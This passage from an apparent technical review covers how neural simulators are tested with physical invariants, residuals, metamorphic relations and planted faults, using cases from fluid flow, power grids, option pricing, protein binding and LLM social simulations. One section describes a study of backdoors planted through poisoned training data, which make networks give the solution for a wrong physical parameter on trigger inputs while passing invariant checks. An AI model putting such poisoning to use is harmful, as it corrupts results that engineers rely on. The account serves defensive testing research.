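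In general, the smallest change that minimizes the linearized residual leaves an error of up to ‖r*‖/σ, where σ is the smallest nonzero factor by which L stretches a field. This mathematics is elementary, and the paper's measurements are more useful. On the 200 test cases, the solver's fields had an average residual of 0.19. A uniform stream of air that passes straight through the wing had a residual of zero in every case, because nothing in it varies and the check omits the condition that air must stop at the surface. A trained network's overly smooth predictions also had smaller residuals than the correct fields in 160 of the 200 cases.

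Adding a penalty for air that moves at the wing's surface did not solve this, whatever the penalty's weight. The grid is too coarse to resolve the thin layer of slow air there, so even the correct fields violate the condition that air at the surface is still, and they violate it more than the uniform stream does.

Some errors don't change the residual, because Le = 0. One example is adding the same constant to the pressure everywhere, since the equations contain only differences in pressure. This error may not matter to someone who wants the lift, because it pushes equally on all sides of the wing. The check also skips the cells next to the wing, where *NeuroForge* expects errors to be concentrated and where they matter a great deal for the lift.

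### A guarantee about residuals

In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to residuals to give a statistical guarantee. A tester runs the network on many inputs, computes the residuals and finds the value that about 90% of them fall below. If new inputs come from the same distribution, a new residual will fall below that value at least 90% of the time.

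Ordinary conformal prediction sets its limit from past errors, so it needs correct answers. This version uses residuals instead, which can be checked without correct answers because an exact solution has a residual of zero. Gopakumar and colleagues tested it with FNOs for waves, fluids and magnetized plasma, and the share of residuals within the limits was close to the target. They suggest sending predictions outside the limits to a solver.

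The guarantee applies to the residuals of future predictions, as the paper acknowledges, and a prediction with a small residual can still have a large error. The main method also ignores boundary conditions. Suppose a network for the wave equation predicts zero everywhere after the starting state. If the check covers only the predicted steps, every residual is zero, so the network gets the narrowest possible limits and never exceeds them. For a linear problem, multiplying the residual limit by K would give a limit on the error, but only if the check includes the starting and boundary conditions.

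Chin keeps the guarantee on the solution by using some solver runs. The prediction interval for a value is

prediction ± q(1 + λ|R|)

where R is the residual at that point, λ sets how much it matters, and q comes from the errors on 200 solved cases. The intervals contained the correct value 89 to 91% of the time on six problems, close to the target of 90%. That rate depends on the solved cases and not on the residual, so it would hold even if the residual were random noise. The residual only decides where the intervals are wide, and Chin notes that this helps only if residual and error are positively correlated.

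### The right solution to a different problem

A prediction can obey every general law of a system and still describe the wrong case. In *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators*, Liu and Liang (2026) corrupted training data so that, on certain inputs, a network predicted the solution for a different physical parameter, such as a higher viscosity. The table gives the results for FNOs.

| Equation | Error on ordinary inputs | Distance from the solution for the wrong parameter | Distance from the correct solution |
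|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.7% | 0.8% | 76% |
| Advection-diffusion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 88% |
| Navier–Stokes | 1.9% | 3.7% | 26% |

The ring shows why such outputs would be hard to catch with invariants. Suppose the substance only spreads out, and the correct next state for (1, 2, 3, 2) is (1.5, 2, 2.5, 2). Stronger diffusion would give (1.9, 2, 2.1, 2), which is wrong here. Both states have a total of 8, no negative cells, the right symmetry and no new maximum. The wrong state would also pass the two tests that caught the shifted prediction, because a real system with stronger diffusion would behave this way over steps of any length.

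The residual can catch the error if the program computes it with the intended diffusion strength. Liu and Liang say that checking each prediction against its intended parameter should detect their corrupted networks. They don't claim that physics checks fail in general. They are concerned about checks that test only whether a field looks like a solution. A residual check that fits the parameter to the prediction would have the same weakness.

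Someone could introduce this kind of error accidentally by pairing inputs with the wrong batch of solver runs, and a held-out test set with the same mistake would not reveal it.

### Why the results differ

The check on the airflow simulations tests more physics than the check on the copper simulations. The copper network predicts only density and velocity, so the forces can't be checked, because that would require pressure or stress. The continuity equation tests only whether material arrives where the predicted velocities carry it. A jet that is too short or in the wrong place can satisfy this equation if the velocities are wrong in a matching way. The airflow residual also includes the momentum equations, which link velocity to pressure, so fewer wrong predictions can satisfy all the equations.

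The spread of the errors matters as well. Suppose one part of the violation is proportional to the error and varies between inputs with standard deviation a. The rest is unrelated to the error and has standard deviation b. The correlation between violation and error is then

a / √(a² + b²)

A correlation of 0.08 means that a is 8% of b. At 0.61, a is 77% of b, and at 0.85 it is about 160%. These conversions are only rough for the airflow results, which are rank correlations. A network whose errors are all about the same size will have a low correlation even if the check works as intended.

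Measurement noise is part of b. The copper fields contain shock fronts and sharp edges, where derivative estimates are poor. Jekel and colleagues did not report the continuity violation of the solver's own fields, so we can't tell how much of the violation came from the measurement. The smooth flow past blunt bodies needs no turbulence model, and *NeuroForge* suggests this made its residual a cleaner signal. But the test bodies in that experiment were larger than any in the training set, which probably also widened the range of errors.

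Training a network to reduce the violation can also make the violation a weaker signal of error. The grid network's correlation between the two was 0.61 without the residual penalty and 0.40 with it. A penalty removes error that the check can detect, so the remaining error is harder to detect with the same check.

Neither study applied both kinds of check to the same predictions, so it is unclear how much each explanation matters. Based on the evidence, I think a full residual is often useful for ranking ordinary predictions, while a single conserved total usually is not.

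### Inputs chosen by a search

All these correlations come from test sets chosen without looking at the violations. A search picks inputs because their violations are large, so the correlations may not hold for those inputs.

Suppose the violation is V = x + 5s, where x is the input's distance from the training data and s is the steepness of its sharpest front. Raising x also raises the error, but raising s raises only the measurement noise. In the test set, x has a standard deviation of 1 and s of 0.1, so the correlation between V and the error is 0.89. Now let a search move the input by up to 3 units in any direction. V rises faster with s than with x, so the search raises s by 2.9 and x by only 0.6. The violation goes up by 15.3, and almost all of the increase is noise. The test-set correlation didn't reveal this problem because steep fronts were rare in the test set.

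This may be why Sun's residual search on porous flow failed to find larger errors, while Polanska and colleagues had more success using residuals to rank realistic inputs. *NeuroForge* shows that even without a search, the link between residuals and errors depends on the inputs. The grid network's correlation between the two fell to 0.31 on new wing angles and rose to 0.75 on new flow speeds.

A search can cause the opposite problem when a designer uses the residual as a filter. Suppose an optimizer searches for a wing with low drag and discards every prediction with a large residual. A uniform stream passing straight through the wing has no drag and no residual, so any error that moves a prediction toward that flow lowers the predicted drag and passes the filter. The optimizer would then favor errors that the filter can't detect.

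More test data would not remove the difficulty entirely. Kang and colleagues prove that no finite set of correct forces determines the force at a new structure. Adding a smooth bump to the energy between the known structures can change the new force by any amount without changing the known ones. Ruling this out requires assuming a limit on how quickly the forces can vary.

A tester can at least remeasure the correlation by running the solver on a sample of the inputs that the search visited, including some with small violations. Twenty solver runs would give only a rough estimate. If the true correlation is 0.6, the measured one could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

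## What a found violation and an empty search each show

Correlations between violations and errors describe whole sets of predictions. A single violation can count against a model without any correlation, through an argument in six steps:

1. The real system obeys the law.
2. The law applies to this input.
3. The input is admissible.
4. The measured violation exceeds the tolerance.
5. Therefore the model is wrong on this input.
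6. Therefore nobody should rely on the model for this use.

If the first four statements are true, the model must be wrong on this input. Whether to stop relying on the model also depends on what its intended use requires.

### What else could be at fault

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and surroundings. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and attributed the deviation to an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They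 tried to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but this time the error was in Newton's theory.

The developer of a neural simulator can likewise blame any of the four assumptions.

The real system may not obey the law. For example, a real pendulum loses energy to friction. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael searched data from two simulated legged robots for polynomial formulas that stay constant. They found none, as expected, because motors, friction and contact with the ground all change the energy. In such cases, the tester can check an energy balance instead. If the network replaces a solver, the tester can run the solver on the same input to see whether the network may only have copied the solver's violation.

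The law may not apply to the input. To make this objection testable, Li and colleagues measure how far a transformed input lies outside the law's domain. For reflection, the score is

D = m/(m + 1)

where m is the largest distance between a mirrored mesh node and the nearest real node, in typical edge lengths. Their artificial symmetric channel scores about 0, and the real mesh with its off-center cylinder scores 0.51. The scores for different laws use different units, so a tester can't compare them.

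A violation found on a physically inadmissible input still counts against a model that reaches such states by itself. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* describes a network that runs inside a simulation of a collapsing star. The states it visited were 73 times as far from the real data as real states were from each other, and their entropy reached 62, while the highest real value was 7.8. No real star could be in those states, but the network still has to handle them or avoid producing them.

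A violation may be numerical noise. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared successive releases of a simulated double pendulum, starting both from the same state. Rounding explains why thirteen pairs of releases ended up far apart, although the gap looked like a change in the physics. The releases in each pair differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after one step, and the difference grew tenfold every 32 steps because the pendulum is chaotic.

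A tester can often narrow down the cause of a violation by changing one assumption at a time. In Reacher, a simulated two-link robot arm widely used to test reinforcement learning, the fingertip's position should follow from the joint angles, but Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found a mismatch of about 10⁻⁸. Rounding was an unlikely cause, because another law, cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, held about a billion times more precisely in the same data. The simulator recorded the angles at the end of each time step but the fingertip position from an earlier stage of the step. When the researchers added one function call to update the position, the mismatch fell to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the fault was in the recording and not in the law or the simulated motion.

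Violations therefore still have some value as evidence despite Duhem's point. His point means that a developer who blames another assumption for a violation should have to show, by a separate check, that the assumption is false.

### From one error to a decision about use

Every neural simulator is wrong on some inputs, so one such error is not enough to reject it. The errors a violation reveals can help decide whether to reject the simulator only if they affect how well it works in use.

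*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* tests this for error measured in advance. Its networks replace the routine that calculates how neutrinos and matter interact in each cell of the star. A run ends when one of the simulation's own checks fails, such as when a signal would travel faster than light. The table compares two groups of networks, each trained five times from different random starting weights.

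| Training data | Error after one step | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| The two innermost cells | 0.150 | 70, 73, 75, 89, 102 |
| 128 cells across the star | 0.023 | 13, 21, 21, 26, 29 |

The errors are for the electron fraction, on test data from both the core and the outer region. The networks with the larger errors survived longer. Over all fourteen networks in the study, the rank correlation between error and survival was +0.73, but this only reflects the difference between narrowly and broadly trained networks. With the type of training held fixed, the correlation was −0.04.

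Fourteen networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a rough 95% interval around the correlation of −0.04 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. It is more striking that survival varied so much between nearly identical networks. Two versions of one network had errors within 3% of each other, but one survived 56 steps and the other 397. Another network ran past 2,000 steps, but the same weights in a faster implementation always stopped at step 293. The two implementations differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵ per call, so no test of the weights alone could have predicted the difference.

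A simulator can run without crashing and still be inaccurate. A network that left every quantity unchanged ran for 300 steps without crashing. In another test, a program sent 99.88% of the cell calculations back to the exact solver. The run completed all 6,000 steps, but the star's central density ended 19.9% too low.

In other cases, error measured in advance can be a good guide to how long a rollout stays accurate. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained small networks to simulate the two-link pendulum Acrobot and counted how many steps each network's rollout stayed close to the true motion. Among the twelve networks trained without a penalty for violations, the rank correlation between this count and the one-step error had a magnitude of 0.93. The count's rank correlation with the violation during the rollout, which a tester can measure without knowing the true motion, had a magnitude of 0.77.

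The results may differ because the Acrobot networks ran alone, while the star networks exchanged results with a solver at every step. Another possible reason is that the Acrobot test measured closeness to the true motion rather than the time until a crash. All the evidence comes from one star, one pendulum and a few networks, so it can't show which result is more typical.

A violation is enough to reject a model when the user needs the quantity that the violated law constrains. If a reservoir operator needs the total volume of water to within 1%, a network whose total violates the water balance by 5% on an ordinary day is unsuitable, however accurate its other predictions are. The same network might still suit an engineer who wants a rough ranking of a thousand designs and will run a solver on the best ten. But if an optimizer chooses the designs, even a small region of violations matters,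 because the optimizer may find it.

### When the search finds nothing

If the search finds no violation, the network may still violate the law, and even if it obeys the law, its predictions may still be wrong.

A network can obey a law and still be wrong, like the one that shifted its prediction for the ring by two cells, because the law also allows wrong states. For example, conservation of energy restricts a frictionless pendulum's angle and speed to a curve, but the correct next state is a single point on that curve. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael prove this more generally for laws that require a formula to equal zero. If the laws leave more freedom than the system's actual motion has, some wrong states satisfy every law and lie as close as you like to the correct one.

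Training with the strongest penalty for violations reduced the violation during a rollout by about a fifth, but it raised the one-step error 64-fold. The rollouts stayed accurate for about 9 steps instead of 46.

How strongly an empty search suggests that the network obeys the law depends on the kind of search.

| Search | What an empty result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random inputs | The failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Rarer failures, and inputs from any other distribution |
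| An optimizer | This optimizer found no failure from these starting points | How common failures are |
| A proof | No input in the stated set breaks the law | Other laws, other inputs and accuracy |

The limit for random inputs comes from a short calculation. If a fraction p of inputs cause a violation, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

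p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n = 3,000 draws produce no violations, the 95% upper limit p on the violation rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would find no violations less than 5% of the time. The draws must be independent, so 3,000 frames from one rollout don't count as 3,000 draws. The limit may also be too weak for the intended use. A model that runs a million times a day could still fail a thousand times a day, and showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million draws without a violation.

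An optimizer that runs the network 3,000 times and finds nothing gives no such limit on the failure rate, because each input depends on the results for earlier ones. If the optimizer starts from ten random inputs, only those ten are independent draws, and the formula gives an upper limit of 26%. The optimizer may also find nothing because it searches poorly. Roy and colleagues' gradient search on POD-DeepONet, for example, found fewer failures when it could change more inputs.

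A proof covers every input in the stated set, including any an optimizer might choose, but only for the property as written, such as Baheri and Laguna Peralta's one-sided limit on mass. Many proofs also assume the network's arithmetic is exact, and the star simulation that stopped at step 293 shows how much rounding can matter in a long run.

### Measuring a test suite with planted faults

An empty search is stronger evidence that a network is sound if the same tests have caught known faults. Software engineers therefore insert faults on purpose and count how many the tests catch. Suppose half of all networks have a serious fault, and a test suite catches half of the faulty ones with no false alarms. Out of 100 networks, 75 pass and 25 of those are faulty, so passing lowers the chance of a fault from a half to a third.

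Besides the divergence test, Li and colleagues tried the reflection and renumbering tests on the ten faults they had planted in their cylinder-flow program. The network failed the reflection test even without a planted fault, so they counted a fault as caught by that test if it changed the violation by more than half.

| Planted fault | Test that caught it |
|---|---|
| Inflow set to zero | Divergence |
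| Nonzero velocity at the walls | Divergence |
| Output not converted to physical units | Divergence |
| Horizontal and vertical velocities swapped | Reflection |
| Mesh connections shuffled | Reflection |
| Some mesh connections removed | None |
| Output doubled | None |
| Sign of the output reversed | None |
| Time step doubled | None |
| Vertical velocity set to zero | None |

The suite caught five of the ten. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on six networks, and on four of them the suite again caught five. On the other two, which were wider or deeper, it missed the shuffled connections and caught four.

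The reflection test can't detect a doubled output because both of the predictions it compares are doubled. If T is the reflection, N the network and c any constant,

‖T⁻¹cN(Tu) − cN(u)‖ / ‖cN(u)‖ = ‖T⁻¹N(Tu) − N(u)‖ / ‖N(u)‖

so the relative violation stays the same. Reversing the sign is the case c = −1. A test against a known total could catch both faults. On the decaying ring, doubling the prediction for (1, 2, 3, 2) would give a total of 14.48 instead of 7.24.

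Tests can also miss a fault because it has the symmetries they check. When Li and colleagues set the vertical velocity to zero at 99% of the nodes, the renumbering test caught the fault on all six networks, because they had chosen the nodes by number. At 100%, no test caught it, because the fault no longer depended on the numbering and a vertical velocity of zero is its own mirror image. To catch this fault, the suite needs a test of a different property rather than more planted faults of the same kind. Comparing even one prediction with the solver's would probably reveal that the vertical velocity was missing.

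The result also depends on the threshold. Removing some mesh connections changed the reflection violation by 32%, so a limit of 30% instead of 50% would have detected this change, perhaps with more false alarms.

A score of five out of ten is weak evidence of how many real faults the suite would catch. Li and colleagues chose and wrote the faults themselves, and they caution against treating the score as a real-world detection rate. Most of the faults are crude programming mistakes that affect every input, whereas a trained network may be wrong on only a few unusual inputs. A more realistic experiment would plant learned faults, for example by training a network on data with the wrong viscosity.

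Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted fifteen faults in simulators of Acrobot and Reacher, including wrong masses, a missing term in the equations of motion and swapped sensor readings. Their method identified the broken law every time in noiseless data. With noise of 0.001, the version that compares whole trajectories identified it in twelve cases.

A second stage looks for the cause by varying one physical constant at a time. Seven of the faults came from an incorrect constant, and without noise this stage identified the constant in all seven. For example, it found that the mass of Acrobot's second link was 1.3 instead of 1. It also correctly did not attribute faults such as the missing term to a constant. With noise, it identified the constant in only two of the seven.

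Comparing the faulty simulator's motion with a trusted simulator's from the same starting states detected all fifteen faults, with or without noise. Unlike this comparison, checking the motion against physical laws showed what was wrong and worked when the two simulators had started from different states.

The size of a planted fault affects whether a test detects it as much as the kind of fault does. At Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2, numerical drift in energy hid even a 30% error in the second link's mass. With a step of 0.05, the same test caught an error of 0.1%. An empty result is therefore easier to interpret if the tester reports the smallest fault the test can detect.

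Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven simulated environments and found no evidence of changed physics. To check that the comparison could detect a change, they deliberately altered Acrobot's code, and the comparison detected the alteration. Their finding of no change covers only the starting states and actions they ran.

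## Economic, social and biological simulators

No known equation governs an economy or a society as precisely as the advection-diffusion-reaction equation governs the ring. To test a simulator of such a system, we need other statements that every correct prediction must satisfy. Some are as reliable as conservation of mass, but others only describe how people have behaved so far.

### What takes the place of a physical law

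| Kind of statement | Examples | When a correct prediction could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A bank's assets equal its liabilities plus its equity. An epidemic model counts each person once. | Never, if the records are complete |
| Symmetry | Changing the currency unit or renumbering identical agents changes nothing real. | When a number or label carries information |
| Conditional rule | Option prices allow no free profit. Supply equals demand. | When trading is expensive or a government fixes prices |
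| Regularity | Households spend a steady share of any extra income. | When people change their behavior |

Identities are true by definition or by counting. Glucose, for example, has six carbon atoms and lactate has three. If a model of metabolism predicts that a cell with no other source of carbon takes in 10 molecules of glucose and releases 25 of lactate, then 60 carbon atoms would go in and 75 would come out. The prediction must be wrong, whatever else is happening in the cell.

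Symmetries are also exact, but they are easy to confuse with claims about behavior. Converting every amount in an economic model from euros to cents should multiply predicted wages by 100 and leave predicted employment unchanged. But actually doubling all wages and prices may change behavior, because people may take a while to notice that they are no richer.

Regularities in past data are the weakest candidates for plausibility tests. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from such data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people adjust to the new policy. Suppose households have spent 80% of past pay rises, which they expected to last. If the government sends everyone a one-time payment, they may save most of it. A test based on the 80% figure would then count a correct prediction as a violation, and a search for the largest violations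 would favor the policies that change behavior.

### Power grids

Power grids combine an economic goal with exact relations. The operator has to choose how much each generator produces so that the grid meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. This problem is called optimal power flow, and several groups have trained neural networks to predict its solution.

In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) test three such networks with 13 metamorphic relations. Some relations change only how a file describes the grid, for example by renumbering its connection points (buses) or reordering the table of lines. Others change the structure without changing the problem, for example by splitting one customer's load in half at the same bus. Before using a pair of inputs, they run a conventional solver on both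 and check that the lowest costs agree.

Microsoft's GridSFM-Open violated all 13 relations on at least one of five grids. On a standard 14-bus grid, renumbering the buses changed one generator's predicted reactive power, which supports the voltage, by 30 megavars, about 30,000 times the tolerance. Reordering the table of lines changed a prediction by twice as much. LUMINA-2M, from Argonne National Laboratory, violated nine relations. The third neural network, GENCO, appeared to violate all 13, but five of these violations disappeared when computed in double precision.

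A violation here does not automatically imply an error, because an optimization problem can have several correct answers. If two identical generators stand side by side, it makes no difference which of them produces more, so a network could switch between them when the numbering changes and be right both times. Let δ be the difference between the two predictions and D the largest difference between any two correct answers. Nair and colleagues prove that at least one prediction is wrong by at least

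(δ − D)/2

For example, if the predictions differ by 10 megawatts and correct answers differ by at most 4, at least one prediction is off by 3 megawatts or more. To estimate D, they started the solver from 27 points on each of 15 problems, and it found essentially one solution to each. On that estimate, 105 of the 106 failures they examined in GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M involved a real error, although the solver may have missed other solutions.

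The errors these tests can prove are often small compared with the networks' usual errors. In the median failure, the largest discrepancy was 0.46 times the network's average error for the same quantity. Even if there were only one correct answer, that discrepancy would prove an error of only about a quarter of the average.

A simpler check, that the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it, would have been enough to find fault with these predictions. No prediction by GridSFM-Open or LUMINA-2M met this requirement to within 10 megawatts and 10 megavars at every bus. Such a network may still give a conventional solver a useful starting point. The metamorphic tests were more useful for finding the cause of the failures. Nair and colleagues used them to find a step in GridSFM-Open's code that assigned plus and minus signs according to the bus numbers. Correcting this step reduced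 the discrepancy in the 14-bus example from 29.6 megavars to less than 0.0001 megavars.

The repairs that made GridSFM-Open more consistent did not guarantee that it became more accurate. With all of them in place, the model passed the renumbering and reordering tests on four grids, but Nair and colleagues could confirm on only one of those grids that its accuracy had not fallen by more than 10%.

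The result of such a test can depend on the network's design rather than its training, as with the FNO's translation symmetry. LUMINA-2M with random weights violated exactly the same relations as the trained version. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026), all 17 configurations failed at least six of 13 relations, but 15 of them had random weights, so this count is weak evidence of how often trained networks fail. Peng and Nair also warn that a random network can look consistent because its output hardly changes with the input.

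### Routes between cities

Nair and colleagues repeated the experiment on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest closed tour through a set of cities. Rotating or mirroring the map doesn't change any distance, so it should not change the length of the tour a network finds. They tested POMO, a network that builds tours one city at a time, on 1,000 maps of each size.

| Cities | Maps on which turning or mirroring changed the tour's length | Average excess over the shortest tour |
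|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 0.023% |
| 50 | 50.1% | 0.126% |
| 100 | 89.5% | 0.348% |

With 100 cities, POMO violated the symmetry on nearly 90% of maps, yet its tours were on average only about a third of a percent too long. The two results are compatible because the test counts any difference in length, however small. A violation proves that at least one of the two tours is not the shortest, and with 100 cities many tours are almost as short as the best one. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than the number of violations. If one tour is 0.2% longer than the other, it must be at least 0.2% longer than the shortest possible tour.

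Renumbering the cities never changed the length of POMO's tours, but a version with random weights also passed this test almost every time.

Even an obvious relation can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. If you add a stop halfway along a road that is already on the shortest tour, the best tour should stay the same. But the reference solver rounds every distance to a whole number, and the rounded lengths of the two halves don't always add up to the rounded length of the whole road. With 100 cities, Nair and colleagues could confirm this relation on only 578 of 1,000 maps, and they left out the rest.

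In another test, a network called DIFUSCO had to choose as many points of a graph as possible without choosing two joined by an edge. Adding an unconnected graph should not change how many points it chooses in the original, but did in 35.6% of cases. The program scaled its scores across all the points, so the new graph shifted the scores in the original. Scaling each connected part separately eliminated these changes.

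### Option prices

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a future date. Suppose options with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 12, 7 and 1 euros. A trader could buy one option at 90 and one at 110 for 13 euros and sell two at 100 for 14, which leaves a euro in hand. At expiry, this combination pays up to 10 euros if the share price is between 90 and 110, and nothing otherwise, so it can never lose money. To rule out such free profits, known as arbitrage, the option price C must be a convex function of the strike K:

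∂²C/∂K² ≥ 0

This rule assumes that the trader can buy and sell at the same price. If buyers pay 0.30 euros more than the quoted price and sellers receive 0.30 less, trading four options costs 1.20 euros and the profit disappears. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices, is therefore a natural basis for a tolerance.

Traders usually describe an option's price by its implied volatility, which is how much the share price would have to fluctuate for a standard formula to give that price. *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (Rodriguez Manzi, 2026), an engineering thesis, compares six networks with SVI, a formula widely used in the industry. Each method had to fill in the missing 30% of a table of volatilities for 25 strikes and 8 expiry dates. The data came from a mathematical model of the market, so the correct values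 were known.

| Method | Root mean square error on missing points | Points flagged for arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0045 | 45.0% |
| U-Net | 0.0048 | 44.9% |
| Convolutional network | 0.0049 | 45.1% |
| Fully connected network | 0.0057 | 44.3% |
| SVI formula | 0.0065 | 0.0% |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.0070 | 45.0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.0072 | 43.2% |

SVI had the fewest violations, but four of the six networks were more accurate, so the method with the fewest violations isn't the most accurate one. Violations also don't help in choosing between the networks, because all six had almost the same rate.

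The test also flagged 8.6% of the points on the correct surfaces, which allow no arbitrage. Rodriguez Manzi attributes this to the coarse grid, but the test itself may be part of the cause. It checks whether the total variance (volatility squared, multiplied by the time to expiry) is convex in the logarithm of the strike, which differs from checking whether the price is convex in the strike. Where the variance curve is level, for example, it can bend slightly downwards without creating arbitrage.

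Rodriguez Manzi added a penalty for these violations to the training objective. In the artificial market, where the rule held, the error fell for three networks, barely changed for another and rose for the other two. On real prices for options on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the penalty made the predicted surfaces more plausible by reducing the violations, but it increased the error of every network tested.

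*Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) measures violations against the bid-ask spread. Of the surfaces its network generated, 88.5% were free of arbitrage. For the rest, the correction needed at the worst point of each surface averaged 15% of half the typical spread, though the largest was 240%. Without the training penalty, about a quarter of the surfaces were free of arbitrage, but most corrections were still smaller than half the spread. A yes-or-no test would have rejected about three quarters of these surfaces, mostly for violations too small to profit from.

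Other violations are too large to ignore. *Meta-Learning Neural Process for Implied Volatility Surfaces with SABR-induced Priors* (2025) tests a network on prices from 9 March 2020, when markets fell sharply at the start of the pandemic. Under the correct form of the convexity test, a basic version of the network predicted an implied volatility surface with large regions of arbitrage, while a version that first learned the usual shape of these surfaces from a standard pricing model produced none.

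### Proteins that should no longer bind

In biology, a tester often has to rely on an expert's expectation. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and networks such as AlphaFold3 predict where such a molecule, called a ligand, will sit. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered pockets so that the ligand should no longer fit. They tested AlphaFold3 and three similar networks on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP in one of three ways:

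- **Removal:** with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which leaves the pocket empty.
- **Packing:** with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- **Inversion:** with amino acids whose size and polarity are very different from the originals.

After either removal or inversion, all four networks still placed the ATP in the original pocket. Packing had more effect, but two networks kept the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. AlphaFold3 behaved similarly on a standard set of 285 protein-ligand pairs. Where its original prediction was correct, it kept the ligand in the same position more than half the time after each type of change.

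To check their expectations, Masters and colleagues used physics-based simulations of the altered proteins to estimate the probability that the ligand stays in the pocket.

| Change to CDK2 | Probability that ATP stays bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Removal | 0.42 |
| Packing | 0.00 |
| Inversion | 0.00 |

The simulations support two of the three expectations. In the removal test, ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, so a network's prediction that it stays in the pocket may well be correct. The packing and inversion results are much better evidence of error, at least for CDK2. Masters and colleagues did not simulate the 285 pairs, so some of those ligands might also stay in their altered pockets.

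The simulations also change the interpretation of another test, in which Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time to weaken its binding. After one addition, only Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the glucose stayed bound with a probability of 0.81 after one addition and 0.06 after two, so Chai-1 probably moved it out too early.

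Masters and colleagues suggest that the networks miss these changes because they rely on a search for related proteins. Altering a few amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so the networks receive much the same information.

A newer network, Boltz-2, seems to have learned some physics but is still biased toward structures close to its training data, according to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026). *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with laboratory measurements and finds that AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 predict how much a mutation deforms a protein with limited accuracy, particularly when the mutation has a strong effect. Such a comparison gives more direct evidence than an expert's expectation, but it requires a measured structure for every mutation.

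### Virtual cells and simulated societies

Virtual-cell models predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when a drug is added or a gene is switched off. *VCBench* (2026) compares nine of them with measurements and finds that the complex models do not consistently outperform simple linear ones. The models' ranking also depends heavily on the measure of accuracy. Invariants could be a useful addition to such comparisons, but few apply because most of these models predict gene activity rather than chemical reactions, so there are no atoms to balance. A tester could still check that reordering the list of genes does not change the predictions, or that switching a gene off does not raise that gene's own predicted activity.

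In simulated societies, language models play the people. The closest thing to a symmetry in these simulations is that descriptions with the same meaning should produce the same behavior. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, each with a description of the character it should play. They cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description, but only 23.0% of the time with a more elaborate description of the same character.

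The same rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points when its opponents followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. Interaction between models also increased the effect for models from Anthropic and Google, but reduced it for one from DeepSeek. Testing one agent at a time may therefore be a poor guide to how sensitive the whole simulation is to wording.

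An agent could pass a rewording test by ignoring its instructions and always doing the same thing. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) therefore also tests whether agents respond to a change that should matter. In this test, an agent managing one hospital's supplies decides whether to send some to another hospital. It should be more willing to send them if the two hospitals share a regional supply arrangement than if each has its own.

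Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, both responded strongly to the arrangement when the prompt explained how it applied to the decision, but Terra was still sensitive to wording. In one version with separate arrangements, Terra sent supplies with a probability of 89.9% under one wording and at most 0.9% under the other three.

These symmetries are less certain than those of a power grid, because no solver can confirm that two descriptions mean the same thing. Greiche and colleagues acknowledge that no independent readers compared their wordings, and they tested only one situation. They also note that passing both tests would not make an agent realistic. For example, a model might switch from never sharing to always sharing under a regional arrangement, while real managers might become only slightly more willing to share.

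Simulated people can also be too similar to each other, which a rewording test would not reveal. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 studies and finds that most compare average behavior with that of real people, but fewer compare variation. Those that do usually find that the language models' behavior varies less than real people's.

### A correct population and a wrong epidemic

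The main argument for using identities outside physics is that checking them takes almost no computation and catches gross faults. Suppose a network predicts how many people in a town of 100,000 are susceptible to a disease, infected or recovered. If the three numbers add up to 104,000, at least one of them is wrong by 1,333 or more, and detecting this requires no knowledge of the disease.

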